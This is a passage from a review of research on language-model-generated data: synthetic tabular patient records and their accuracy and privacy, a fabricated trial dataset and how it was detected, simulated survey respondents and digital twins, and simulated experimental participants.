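Training on generated records lowered accuracy, whatever the hallucination rate. With gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tables, the median AUROC on California hospital discharges fell from 0.81 with real records to 0.67 with generated ones. The median loss was at least 0.09 on eight of the 12 datasets. A small neural network lost much less, at most 0.034 on ten of the 12. Pilgram and colleagues describe the losses as low, which fits the neural network better than the trees. They also warn that other uses may be more sensitive, such as a clinical trial that matches each patient with a generated patient to form a control group.

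None of the seven generators was a language model. They were decision trees, random forests, Bayesian networks and four kinds of neural network.

### Generating rows and filtering them

A team with data from 40 patients can rarely train a reliable predictive model. *Curated LLM* (Seedat, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) presents CLLM, a method for such small datasets, which it defines as those with fewer than 100 real rows. The method uses a language model to generate extra rows, then discards the doubtful ones.

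The prompt gives the dataset's purpose, the meaning of each column, and the real rows with their outcomes. After the model generates new rows, a program trains a classifier on only the real rows, saving copies at several points during training. Each copy estimates the probability that a generated row has the right outcome, and the program averages these estimates.

Suppose the LLM generates a record of a healthy 25-year-old who died of Covid. A classifier trained on real records, saved at five stages of training, puts the chance of death at 12, 8, 5, 3 and 2%, an average of 6%. Because the estimate is low at every stage, the program drops the record as probably mislabeled. It also measures uncertainty, which helps it distinguish such records from cases that are hard to predict.

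Seedat and colleagues illustrated the generation step with GPT-4 and records of Covid patients in Brazil. The table shows the performance of classifiers trained on the generated rows. TVAE is a neural generator that learns only from the rows it receives.

| Real rows available | GPT-4 with column descriptions | GPT-4 with numbers only | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
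| 100 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

GPT-4's advantage depended on having descriptions of the columns. With them, its score was almost the same for 20 real rows as for 200, so most of the useful information probably came from what GPT-4 had learned about Covid in training.

Groups with few or no real rows gained the most. With 20 real patients, zero to three of whom had kidney disease, GPT-4's rows raised accuracy for kidney patients by 4.5 percentage points over training on the real rows alone, while TVAE's rows lowered it by 18 points. Kidney patients were among the five groups that gained most, so the typical gain was smaller.

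The filter's classifier is trained only on the few real patients, so it may reject a correct row about an unusual person who resembles none of them. This would remove some of the variety that the language model was supposed to add.

Filtering has also had disappointing results in the related task of adding rows for a rare outcome. Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification*, report that rechecking the outcomes of generated rows did not work on nearly half of their datasets, because the checking model had learned from the same imbalanced data. They instead tried to generate more varied rows from the start. Earlier methods began every prompt with the same words, such as "Income is ≥200K", and tended to produce similar rows. Nguyen and colleagues add a randomly chosen fact, such as an education level, to each prompt. They also fine-tune the model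 only on rare cases and blends of them. Their method ranked first on five of ten datasets and second on three in a comparison with eight other methods.

### When other generators or more real rows do better

CLLM's advantage shrinks as the amount of real data grows. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on six datasets, with between 30 and 500 real rows. They trained a predictive model on the rows each method generated, tested it on real cases, and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 8. The table gives the average ranks of five of the methods.

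| Method | Language model? | 30 rows | 60 rows | 120 rows | 200 rows | 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFine | Yes | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| CLLM | Yes | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| EPIC | Yes | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| TabPFN | No | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| TabSyn | No | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 2.9 |

ReFine, the team's own method, extracts if-then rules from decision trees trained on the real rows, puts them in the prompt, and then filters out doubtful rows and overproduced types. It led or tied for the lead up to 200 rows. At 500 rows, it trailed TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, and TabSyn, a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic rows.

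Part of the language models' success may come from having memorized the datasets. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested for this and found signs of memorization in two of the six datasets, including the Adult census table. With 30 real Adult rows, CLLM scored 73 out of 100, close to the 77 of a model trained on the full real data. On a dataset called Game, which showed no sign of memorization, CLLM scored 54 with either 30 or 500 real rows. With 500 rows, TabSyn scored 80, and the real data gave 86. A hospital's unpublished records are more like Game than Adult, because a language model is less likely to have seen them in training.

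The comparison also has no column for a model trained on the 30 real rows alone, so it ranks the generators without showing whether adding generated data helps.

GReaT did badly with larger tables in the TabStruct benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, where it was the only language model among 13 generators. The benchmark used 23 real datasets with between 345 and 98,050 rows, and results were scaled so that the best performer on each dataset got 1 and poor ones got close to 0. For predicting the usual target column, GReaT averaged 0.23, compared with 0.91 for SMOTE, which blends real rows, and 0.76 and 0.78 for the diffusion models TabSyn and TabDiff. When every column took a turn as the target, GReaT averaged 0.20 and the three diffusion models 0.72 or 0.73. Jiang and colleagues attribute GReaT's poor results to the fact that language models write a row's columns in sequence, so the first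 values cannot be adjusted to fit the later ones, whereas a diffusion model adjusts all columns together.

GReaT dates from 2022, though, and its score is a poor predictor of how well other language-model methods work. *Generating Realistic Tabular Data with Large Language Models* (2024) describes Pred-LLM, which also fine-tunes a language model on the rows but has it generate the outcome only after the rest of the row is complete. On a breast cancer dataset, classifiers trained on real rows reached 97% accuracy, compared with 95% for Pred-LLM's rows, 91% for TVAE's and 58% for GReaT's.

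In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) compared three neural generators, including TVAE, with four simple methods on eight datasets cut down to between 200 and 20,000 rows. Shrivastava registered the hypothesis and analysis in advance and did not test any language models. The best simple method, usually a form of SMOTE, beat all three neural generators in 40 of the 49 combinations of dataset and size, though the gap between the top two methods was often smaller than the random variation between runs.

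In that study's Adult results, AUROC rose from 0.855 for models trained on 200 real rows to 0.889 with 1,000 and 0.909 with 10,000. Models trained on rows that SMOTE generated from 200 real ones reached at most 0.841, slightly worse than with the 200 real rows themselves. Sampling each column independently from its real frequencies gave 0.488, no better than guessing, even though each column's distribution matched the real data.

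For a team that already has a few hundred rows, SMOTE is the baseline that other generators need to outperform, and collecting data from more patients usually helps more than switching generators. The case for language models is strongest below about 100 rows, on subjects well covered in their training data.

### Rows that repeat real people

A generator fine-tuned on patient records can reproduce some of them. The risk is greatest when the table is small, because a large model can memorize it instead of learning its patterns. That is also when teams most want extra rows. Seedat and colleagues avoid fine-tuning partly because of this risk. A language model also writes numbers as text, so it can repeat a long number from its training data digit for digit. According to *When Tables Leak*, this creates weaknesses that conventional generators do not have.

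More accurate methods tend to be less private, as Pelusi and colleagues found with fine-tuning, but there are exceptions. On one TabStruct privacy measure, where copies of the real data score 0 and higher scores are safer, SMOTE scored 0.19 and GReaT 0.52. TabDiff scored 0.57, and its data was far more useful than GReaT's for prediction, so choosing less useful data does not reliably improve privacy.

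A model given only summary statistics, as in Barr and colleagues' study, has no access to individual rows. But a column's minimum and maximum are real patients' values, and an extreme value may identify the patient. Rounding the limits of the range would avoid this.

### A fabricated clinical trial

Generated patient records can be used to fabricate a study, as Andrea Taloni and colleagues showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in November 2023. They asked GPT-4, connected to a tool that runs code, for data on patients with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. They told it to make one type of corneal transplant come out better than another. It produced records for about 300 patients that showed the requested result, although a real trial had found similar outcomes for the two operations.

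The news team at *Nature* then asked Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu of the University of Manchester to screen the table for signs of fabrication. They found several:

- Many patients' recorded sex did not fit their first names.
- Patients' vision and eye scans before surgery had no correlation with the same measurements afterward.
- Too many ages ended in 7 or 8.

The missing correlation is the same kind of fault as the BMI error in Barr's table. But Wilkinson and Lu already knew the data were fake, so the exercise shows which traces GPT-4 left, not how often a journal would catch them. A careful fabricator could also ask GPT-4 to include the missing correlation.

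Language models can do some of this screening. Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, gave two models samples of 20 rows and asked whether each was real or synthetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in all 50 of its verdicts on the Adult table, relying mostly on impossible combinations, such as a diploma that did not match the recorded years of education. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, called 98% of the Adult samples real and was right 52% of the time.

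Gemini's success only partly carried over to a second census table, which stores categories as number codes. It made no errors when the prompt contained only the rows, but when the prompt also included summary statistics, it classified every synthetic sample from one of the three generators as real. Two human judges did better than Llama but usually worse than Gemini. These results are limited evidence because more than 90% of the planned trials on the Adult table failed for technical reasons, which left about ten samples for many comparisons.

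The synthetic samples also came from two neural generators and a copula, not from a language model. Tables written by recent language models may be harder to catch this way. For example, Gemini relied mainly on mismatches between the diploma and the years of education, and GenScript's rows never had any. A trained classifier is another option. In *Generating Realistic Tabular Data with Large Language Models*, one detected 73% of Pred-LLM's rows and more than 92% of those from other generators. But its training data included real rows from the same source, which a journal reviewer who suspects a dataset usually doesn't have.

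## How closely do simulated survey answers match those of real people?

Simulated respondents can produce the right figure for a country while giving wrong answers for the people in it, so researchers have to judge accuracy separately for national totals, subgroups, individuals, and events after the model's training.

Much of the recent evidence comes from a series of tests by Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people and so gains if simulated ones look bad. But it publishes its prompts and the simulation's error on each question, and it reports the cases where simulation worked.

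### National totals

In its first test, Verasight gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the demographics and party of 1,500 of its real respondents and had it predict how each would answer three questions. The model's estimate of President Trump's overall approval was about 4 points off, only slightly more than two real polls might differ. On a new question about local zoning rules, the model put the wrong side in the lead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. Morris, in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, reports average errors from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model.

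Verasight switched to GPT-5 for its *Synthetic Sampling Report II* and added each person's voting history and view of Trump's tariffs. Predictions of the 2026 congressional vote improved, but predictions of Trump's approval got worse, and simulated answers on immigration were still far from real ones.

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, then built the strongest pipeline they could, called THESEUS. It works as follows:

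1. A program draws 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and adds facts about each person's area, such as its median income and its 2020 presidential vote.
2. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight respondents predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the full profile, reasons about it step by step, and states a probability for every answer to 16 questions.
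4. The program weights the results to match the population and compares them with the real answers of the 15,000.

Across the 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points per answer option. The table shows eight of these questions. Its last column gives the error as the share of generated answers in the wrong option, which is the total variation distance (TVD) as a percentage.

| Question | Options | Average error per option | Answers in the wrong option |
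|---|---|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Easier high-skill immigration | 5 | 4.1 points | 10% |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 points | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Likelihood of voting for a new party | 5 | 10.1 points | 25% |
| Federal budget priorities | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
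| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

Measuring error per option makes simulated answers look more accurate than they are on questions with many options. For example, THESEUS put about the same share of answers in the wrong options on tariffs as on deportation, but its error per option was much lower on tariffs.

The first two results are good. Both questions depend almost entirely on party, ideology and past votes, which were all in the profiles, and pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval for a model to learn from. Those polls also limit the value of the simulated results, since anyone can look up Trump's approval. The worst result was for an event after GPT-5.4's training, so the model's only information about it came from the question.

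The prompt given to GPT-5.4 also included part of the answer, namely that 2–5% of people say "don't know" to familiar questions and 18–35% to obscure ones about policy. A researcher would need earlier human surveys to know such figures. The whole pipeline also needs a lot of human data. Morris and colleagues put the cost of 15,000 interviews at $65,000 to $70,000, although the same interviews can be used for many later questions.

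One way to judge an error of 6.6 points is to ask how many real people would do as well. If a share p of the population gives an answer, a random sample of n people will miss that share by an average of about

0.8 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

If half the population gives an answer, a sample of 1,000 people misses the true share by 1.3 points on average. An average miss of 6.6 points corresponds to a sample of about 37 people, and one of 12.8 points to about 10. THESEUS's best question corresponds to a sample of about 490 people. For rarer answers, the equivalent samples are even smaller.

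Simulating more people does little to reduce error. When Morris and colleagues raised the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so almost none of the error came from random sampling.

Having the model reason step by step about each profile cut the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Claude left the error almost unchanged, which suggests that the two make many of the same mistakes. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the model treated the news summary as a guide to how every person should answer.

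Another change, called anchoring, did help. The researcher asks a model directly what share of the country would give each answer, then shifts all the simulated respondents' probabilities until their average is halfway to that estimate. If the simulated respondents average 40% support and the direct estimate is 50%, the result becomes 45%. Anchoring improved results on difficult questions about recent events, but it makes the final figure partly the model's direct forecast of national opinion.

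Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the error to the predicted attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to GPT-5.4. This split is rough because the 3.6 points are the error on party, ideology and the other predicted attitudes, and that error need not cause an equal error on a question about tariffs.

Accuracy was much worse outside politics. In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, then asked them of 2,000 real adults and simulated versions of the same people. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compares the results, which Morris and colleagues also summarize. GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions on health care, society, education, technology, daily life and politics, with 305 answer options in total. The simulated share choosing each option was off by an average of 14.5 percentage points. With nearly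 six options per question, this means that about 43% of the generated answers to a typical question would have to move to a different option to match the real distribution. The team left questions that allowed several answers out of the main analysis because the simulated results were so inaccurate.

The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that runs some of the best-known surveys in the United States, reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026). It built digital twins and gave them questions from its own polling, and they estimated public opinion poorly. The twins also made some answers look nearly universal (chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Pew has a stake in the result, since it believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public.

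### How good are the human surveys?

Surveys of real people have errors too, and some of the fairest comparisons include those errors. In a 2025 comparison across four countries, small and skewed human samples did better than all six language models tested.

A skewed sample gives wrong results only to the extent that the groups in it disagree. Suppose 60% of graduates and 45% of other adults support a policy, and 30% of the population are graduates. True support is 49.5%. A sample with twice the correct share of graduates would show 54%, an error of 4.5 points, plus some random error if the sample is small. Weighting by education would remove the 4.5 points. A language model's error is not limited by the differences between groups, and weighting cannot remove an error in the answers themselves.

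Human samples can also be badly wrong. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports on work led by Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Ben Warner of LSE and Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences. The team ran the same questionnaire, with the same quotas, on several commercial panels of real people. Estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20 points between panels, mostly because the panels contained different kinds of people. The team also found that synthetic data could capture "central tendencies similar to real respondents", which is weaker than matching the whole distribution.

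Electric Twin and Verasight have opposite interests, but the finding about human panels matters for both. Verasight treated its own panel as the truth when it scored THESEUS, so some of the 6.6-point gap may come from errors in the panel. But THESEUS took its political attitudes from the same panel, which should have narrowed the gap.

### Subgroups

A national total can be right while the groups within it are wrong in opposite directions, as in the generated table that had the correct share of satisfied adults but no gap between richer and poorer ones. THESEUS made errors of this kind, pulling both parties toward an even split. Its average error was 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents, compared with 6.6 for the total. The errors by education ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 points, and most of those by race and age were in the high single digits. The largest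 errors were in the parties, which are large groups, whereas in an ordinary poll the least certain figures are those for the smallest groups, because they contain the fewest people.

The way THESEUS assigns attitudes may explain part of this. It predicts party, ideology and past vote with separate models, each using only a person's demographics and location. Suppose half the people of a certain age, race and region are Democrats and half voted for Trump. If the program draws party and vote separately, both shares will be correct, but about a quarter of these people will be Democrats who voted for Trump, many more than in reality. GPT-5.4 would then reasonably give many of the Democrats it simulates answers near the middle.

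In Verasight's first test, the average error for Black and Hispanic respondents was about 15 points, and errors for the smallest groups reached 30 points. Morris put the average error over all subgroups at 8 points in the original report, and Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later put it at 10.

Pew also found that accuracy varied widely between groups, with especially high error for Republicans and Black adults. But its twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, whereas THESEUS made the parties too similar. A researcher therefore cannot assume that simulated gaps are always too wide or too narrow, and needs human data from the same groups to correct them.

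### Outcomes the model could not have seen

Most of these tests use questions that people had already answered, so leakage could have helped the models. Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate elections ruled this out by freezing forecasts for 14 competitive races five weeks before Election Day.

For each state, the program drew 1,000 personas from a detailed population model that the team had adjusted to match the state's 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. A version of GPT-6 then gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight compared the forecasts with the early returns and with polling averages from the same day.

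| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between the two main candidates, so an 8.3-point error in the margin means each candidate's share was about 4 points off. These errors are therefore not directly comparable with the 6.6 points for THESEUS.

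Much of the difference between the two methods comes from their average lean. The square of the typical error is the square of the average lean plus the variance from race to race. Removing the lean leaves a typical error of 6.0 points for the simulated respondents and 5.1 for the polls. The simulation would therefore have been only slightly worse if a forecaster could have corrected for each method's lean in advance, but the lean isn't known until the votes are counted.

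The polls were better on all three measures, but the evidence is limited. Calling one more winner correctly out of 14 could easily be luck. The races also took place on the same day and under the same national mood, so they amount to fewer than 14 independent tests. Both forecasts date from five weeks before the vote, so the result doesn't show how simulated respondents would compare with the final polls, which usually draw on newer information.

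The simulation also relied partly on human data. Its personas already reflected how each state had voted in 2024, and a state's last result is a strong guide to its next one, so it is harder to judge what GPT-6 added.

Verasight also compared the simulated voters with subgroup estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but underestimated their size. It did worst on young voters, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024, because a persona's party and past vote give the model little information about these groups.

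Verasight describes this as one of the first public tests of its kind, if not the first, but an earlier study by Argyle and colleagues is a partial example. In that study, GPT-3's error on the Republican share was largest for 2020, the only election that came after its training. Three elections are too few to show that the missing information caused the larger error.

Verasight also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before its organizers had published the results. A comparison with the real answers is still to come, and will show whether the method does any better on opinions than on votes.

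### Individuals

Published results on digital twins seem to conflict. Two well-known studies found that twins come close to the people they are based on, but a third found only a weak relationship.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. A language model then responded to surveys and experiments as each person, with that person's transcript in its prompt. The participants took the same surveys and experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. With only demographic information in its prompt, the model reached 71%, so the interviews closed about half of the gap between that and people's own consistency.

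Twin-2K-500, a public dataset by Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), uses questionnaires in place of interviews. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions in four rounds, on topics such as personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The last round repeated some earlier questions to measure how consistent people were. LLM "twins" built from the participants' other answers gave the same answers as the participants about 72% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers about 82% of the time, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as the participants themselves.

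*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found a weak match between people and LLM twins built from their earlier answers to over 500 questions. Across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, the average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was about 0.2. At this correlation, if answers follow a bell curve, comparing two random people's twins would correctly predict which person scores higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

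Both kinds of result can be true because they measure different things. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes/no question that 80% of them answer with "yes", and their twins also say "yes" 80% of the time:

| | Person says yes | Person says no |
|---|---|---|
| Twin says yes | 672 | 128 |
| Twin says no | 128 | 72 |

The twins are right for 744 people, or 74.4%. If people repeat their own answers 87.5% of the time, the twins are 74.4 ÷ 87.5 = 85% as accurate as people repeating themselves. But the correlation in this table is only 0.2.

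The accuracy figure is high mostly because "yes" is the common answer. Twins that answered "yes" and "no" at random, in the same proportions, would be right for 68% of people, or 78% of the ceiling. A program that always answered "yes" would be right for 80%, or 91% of the ceiling, which is better than the twins did. The correlation is not inflated in this way, because it measures whether the people who say "no" are the ones whose twins say "no".

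The correlation also has a human ceiling below 1. In this example, a person's two answers have a correlation of about 0.61, so the twins' correlation of 0.2 is about a third of that ceiling. The same table can therefore support a claim of 85% or 33%, depending on the measure.

The interviews in Park's study were still useful, since adding them raised accuracy well above that of demographic twins. The tests also differed in difficulty. The General Social Survey has run since 1972 and researchers have written a great deal about it, so a model has much to draw on. The 19 new studies covered more varied and less familiar subjects. In those studies, twins given hundreds of a person's answers were only modestly more accurate than the same language model given no information about the person.

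Errors about individuals can also cancel out in a total. In Verasight's first test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly simulated approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump, yet the national approval figure was only about 4 points off, presumably because errors in the other direction offset many of these. The simulated answers could have given a rough estimate of Trump's approval, but they would have misled anyone using them to decide which voters to contact.

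## Do simulated participants reproduce the results of experiments?

A poll asks how many people support a policy. An experiment asks whether something changes that number. The researcher randomly assigns people to conditions, for example by showing half of them a message in favor of the policy and the other half nothing. The difference between the two groups is the treatment effect. Because only the difference matters, a simulation can get the level of support badly wrong and still give the right result:

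| | Support without message | Support with message | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| Simulation A | 55% | 61% | 6 points |
| Simulation B | 40% | 52% | 12 points |

Simulation A would make a poor poll, since it is 15 points too high, but it gets the experiment exactly right. Simulation B matches the real people who saw no message and doubles the effect. In general,

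simulated effect = true effect + (error with the message − error without it).

If a persona leans too far toward one party, the error may be the same in both conditions and cancel out when they are compared. But a model may react more strongly to the message than a distracted person would, because the message is the only difference between the two prompts. This error would remain in the estimated effect.

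### Predicting 70 survey experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favor of simulation. The team collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, all preregistered, meaning the researchers had fixed their plans publicly in advance. GPT-4 answered each experiment's questions as a range of simulated Americans, and the team compared its answers across conditions to estimate each treatment effect. Across 476 effects, the predicted and real values had a correlation of 0.85, and human forecasters did no better.

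The final version, published in *Nature* in July 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and again finds a strong correlation. It adds 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once. The correlation was lower for these, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

To check for leakage, the team separately analyzed the experiments that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation remained high, so memorization of the results cannot be the main explanation. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) is skeptical of using simulated respondents to measure opinion but calls language models excellent at prediction. He cites work by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of economics trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy.

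Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is double the real effect. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology says GPT-4's predictions were around twice the real effects.

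Exaggerated effects, like answers that vary too little, mislead anyone using the simulation to plan a study. If the predicted effect is twice the real size, the planned sample will be a quarter as large as it should be, which cuts the chance of detecting the real effect from 80% to 29%. Researchers could correct for a stable exaggeration by scaling down every prediction, but its size seems to depend on the model. *LLMs in the Lab* reports a small test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on two tasks. All three got the direction of the human effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size, and Perplexity came closest.

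Many of these effects can be guessed without running the experiments, since human forecasters predicted them about as well as GPT-4 did. The two sets of predictions combined were still more accurate than either alone.

### Effects that people did not show

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, randomly selected 50 articles from five leading journals in psychology and management. All of them reported scenario experiments, in which participants read about a situation and respond to it. The team gave GPT-4 the same scenarios, generated 1.5 times as many simulated participants as each original study had, and repeated the original analyses.

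Tsinghua SEM, the team's management school, announced the journal version in August 2025. That version covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

| | GPT-4, 154 experiments | Three models, 156 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 76% | 73–81% |
| Interaction effects reproduced | 47% | 46–63% |
| Significant results where people showed no significant effect | 72% | 68–83% |

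A main effect is the effect of one treatment. An interaction occurs when the effect of one treatment depends on something else, such as a second treatment. "Reproduced" means that the simulated effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the human one.

The first row is weak evidence that simulated participants reproduce experiments, because it covers only effects that were significant in people. For GPT-4, 317 of 417 such effects (76%) came out the same way as in people. A program that always predicted a significant effect in the direction the authors expected would score close to 100%.

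Journals mostly publish significant results, and the direction of the effect is often obvious from the scenario. For example, most readers could guess that employees will rate a manager as less fair after the manager takes credit for their work. Reproducing such results is therefore weak evidence that a model simulates people well. Experiments where people showed no effect are more informative, because a model that just produces the effect the scenario suggests will get them wrong.

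The table's last row shows that the models got most of them wrong. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas for treatments, of which 30 work, and tests them all on simulated participants. At GPT-4's rates, about 23 of the 30 that work would come out significant, and so would about 50 of the 70 that do not. Of those 73 treatments, 31% work, compared with 30% of the original 100.

This calculation is rough because the 76% includes only results in the right direction, while the 72% includes results in either direction. Some of the human null results may also reflect real effects that the original studies were too small to detect. Cui and colleagues mention this more optimistic reading, in which GPT-4 amplifies weak effects. Rerunning those studies with more human participants could settle the question.

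The simulated effects were also too large, by a factor of two to three in the journal version. In the GPT-4 test, only 19% of the simulated confidence intervals contained the original effect. The narrow spread of generated answers may explain part of this. A 0.4-point difference is 0.2 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 2, but 0.4 when it is 1.

GPT-4 reproduced fewer results on sensitive subjects such as race and ethics. Cui and colleagues suggest that its training makes it avoid answers that might seem prejudiced. If so, a simulated experiment on discrimination could find none even where real people discriminate. GPT-4 also reproduced 69% of main effects when the team had to adapt the original materials, for example by describing a picture in words, compared with 80% when they did not.

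The team's check for leakage was weaker than the one by Hewitt and colleagues. The team asked GPT-4 for details of several of the articles, which it could not supply. But abstracts are usually free online and include the main finding, and a model can favor a published result without being able to recall the paper's details. Leakage would inflate the 76%, though it would not explain the false effects.

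### How a tiny bias becomes a finding

Generated participants cost almost nothing, so a researcher may create a very large number of them. Suppose a message has no effect on people but shifts the model's answers by 0.03 standard deviations. On a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.06 points, a difference few readers would care about.

The standard error of the difference between two arms with n rows each, in standard deviations, is √(2 ÷ n). With 10,000 rows per arm it is about 0.014, and dividing the bias by it gives z = 0.03 ÷ 0.014 ≈ 2.1. Anything beyond 1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level, so the researcher reports an effect that does not exist. With fewer rows, the same bias would usually go unnoticed:

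| Rows per arm | Standard error | Expected z | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.7 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 2.1 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 6.7 | nearly 100% |

In a well-run experiment on real people, the chance of a false finding stays at 5% however many people take part. Adding generated rows, however, only narrows the confidence interval around the model's bias. At 100,000 rows per arm, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.021 to 0.039, which looks like a precise measurement of a small effect.

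The significance test is still valid, but it tests whether the model gives different answers to two different prompts. Given enough rows, the result will nearly always be significant. If the generated answers also have half the standard deviation of human answers, the same bias is twice as large in standard deviations, and 2,500 rows per arm give the same z of 2.1.

The samples in Cui's study were far too small for a bias of 0.03 to explain the results. GPT-4 produced 82,870 records for 154 experiments, or about 540 each. In a simple experiment with two arms of 270, an effect has to reach about 0.17 standard deviations to be significant. So most of the effects that appeared in GPT-4's data but not in the human data were probably at least that large. A researcher who generated 10,000 rows per arm would have found even more effects that people did not show.

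### Groups that discuss before deciding

Some experiments study groups, which are expensive to recruit and coordinate. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated a set of foreign policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues had published in 2022. Those experiments tested three known biases:

- Prospect theory: people take more risks when a choice describes lives lost instead of lives saved, here in an epidemic.
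- Intentionality bias: people see more hostile intent in a military incident when it kills someone.
- Reactive devaluation: people think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary.

In the human study, 760 people decided alone, 406 groups discussed as equals, and 365 groups advised a leader who made the decision. In the simulation, each participant was a GPT-4o agent with a persona drawn from the original survey. In each round, every agent read the group's chat and either posted a message or passed. At the end, each agent privately recorded a decision. The group's decision was the leader's answer if it had a leader, and the median answer otherwise.

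The team then classified every effect as significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant, and checked whether the effects for people and agents fell in the same class.

| Bias | Individuals | Groups of equals | Groups with a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Match | Match | Match |
| Intentionality bias | Match | Significant only in people | Match |
| Reactive devaluation | Match | Match | Significant only in agents |

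In groups, the direction of the effect was the same in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least as well about 11% of the time, and the six comparisons cover only three tasks. The agents did best on the prospect theory task, but it is a version of one of the most famous problems in psychology, which was surely in GPT-4o's training data.

Among individuals, reactive devaluation was the only task where people showed no significant effect. GPT-4o without personas reproduced the other two effects but also showed a significant effect for reactive devaluation. With personas, it showed no significant effect on that task, matching the human data. Only this result distinguishes the two prompts, and one null case is too few to show that personas prevent false effects.

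Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict who responds most to a treatment. They checked 108 combinations of treatment and personal characteristic for differences in response, such as whether older people react more strongly to the loss framing. The results for people and agents matched in 91 combinations (84.3%), but in all 91 neither group showed a significant difference. Only people showed one in 6 of the other combinations, and only agents did in the remaining 11. Always predicting "no difference" would have matched the human result in 102 combinations (94%).

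The error is the reverse of the one in Cui's study, where almost all the human cases were either known effects, which a program that always predicts an effect would get right, or null results scored separately. Here nearly every human case is null, so a program that never predicts an effect would score high.

On intentionality bias and reactive devaluation, members of simulated groups also gave final answers more similar to one another's than members of human groups did. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulated groups to choose which treatments to test on real ones. Their group results come from one model released in 2024, and they tested newer models only on the individual tasks, without personas.

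### Centaur, a model trained on experiments

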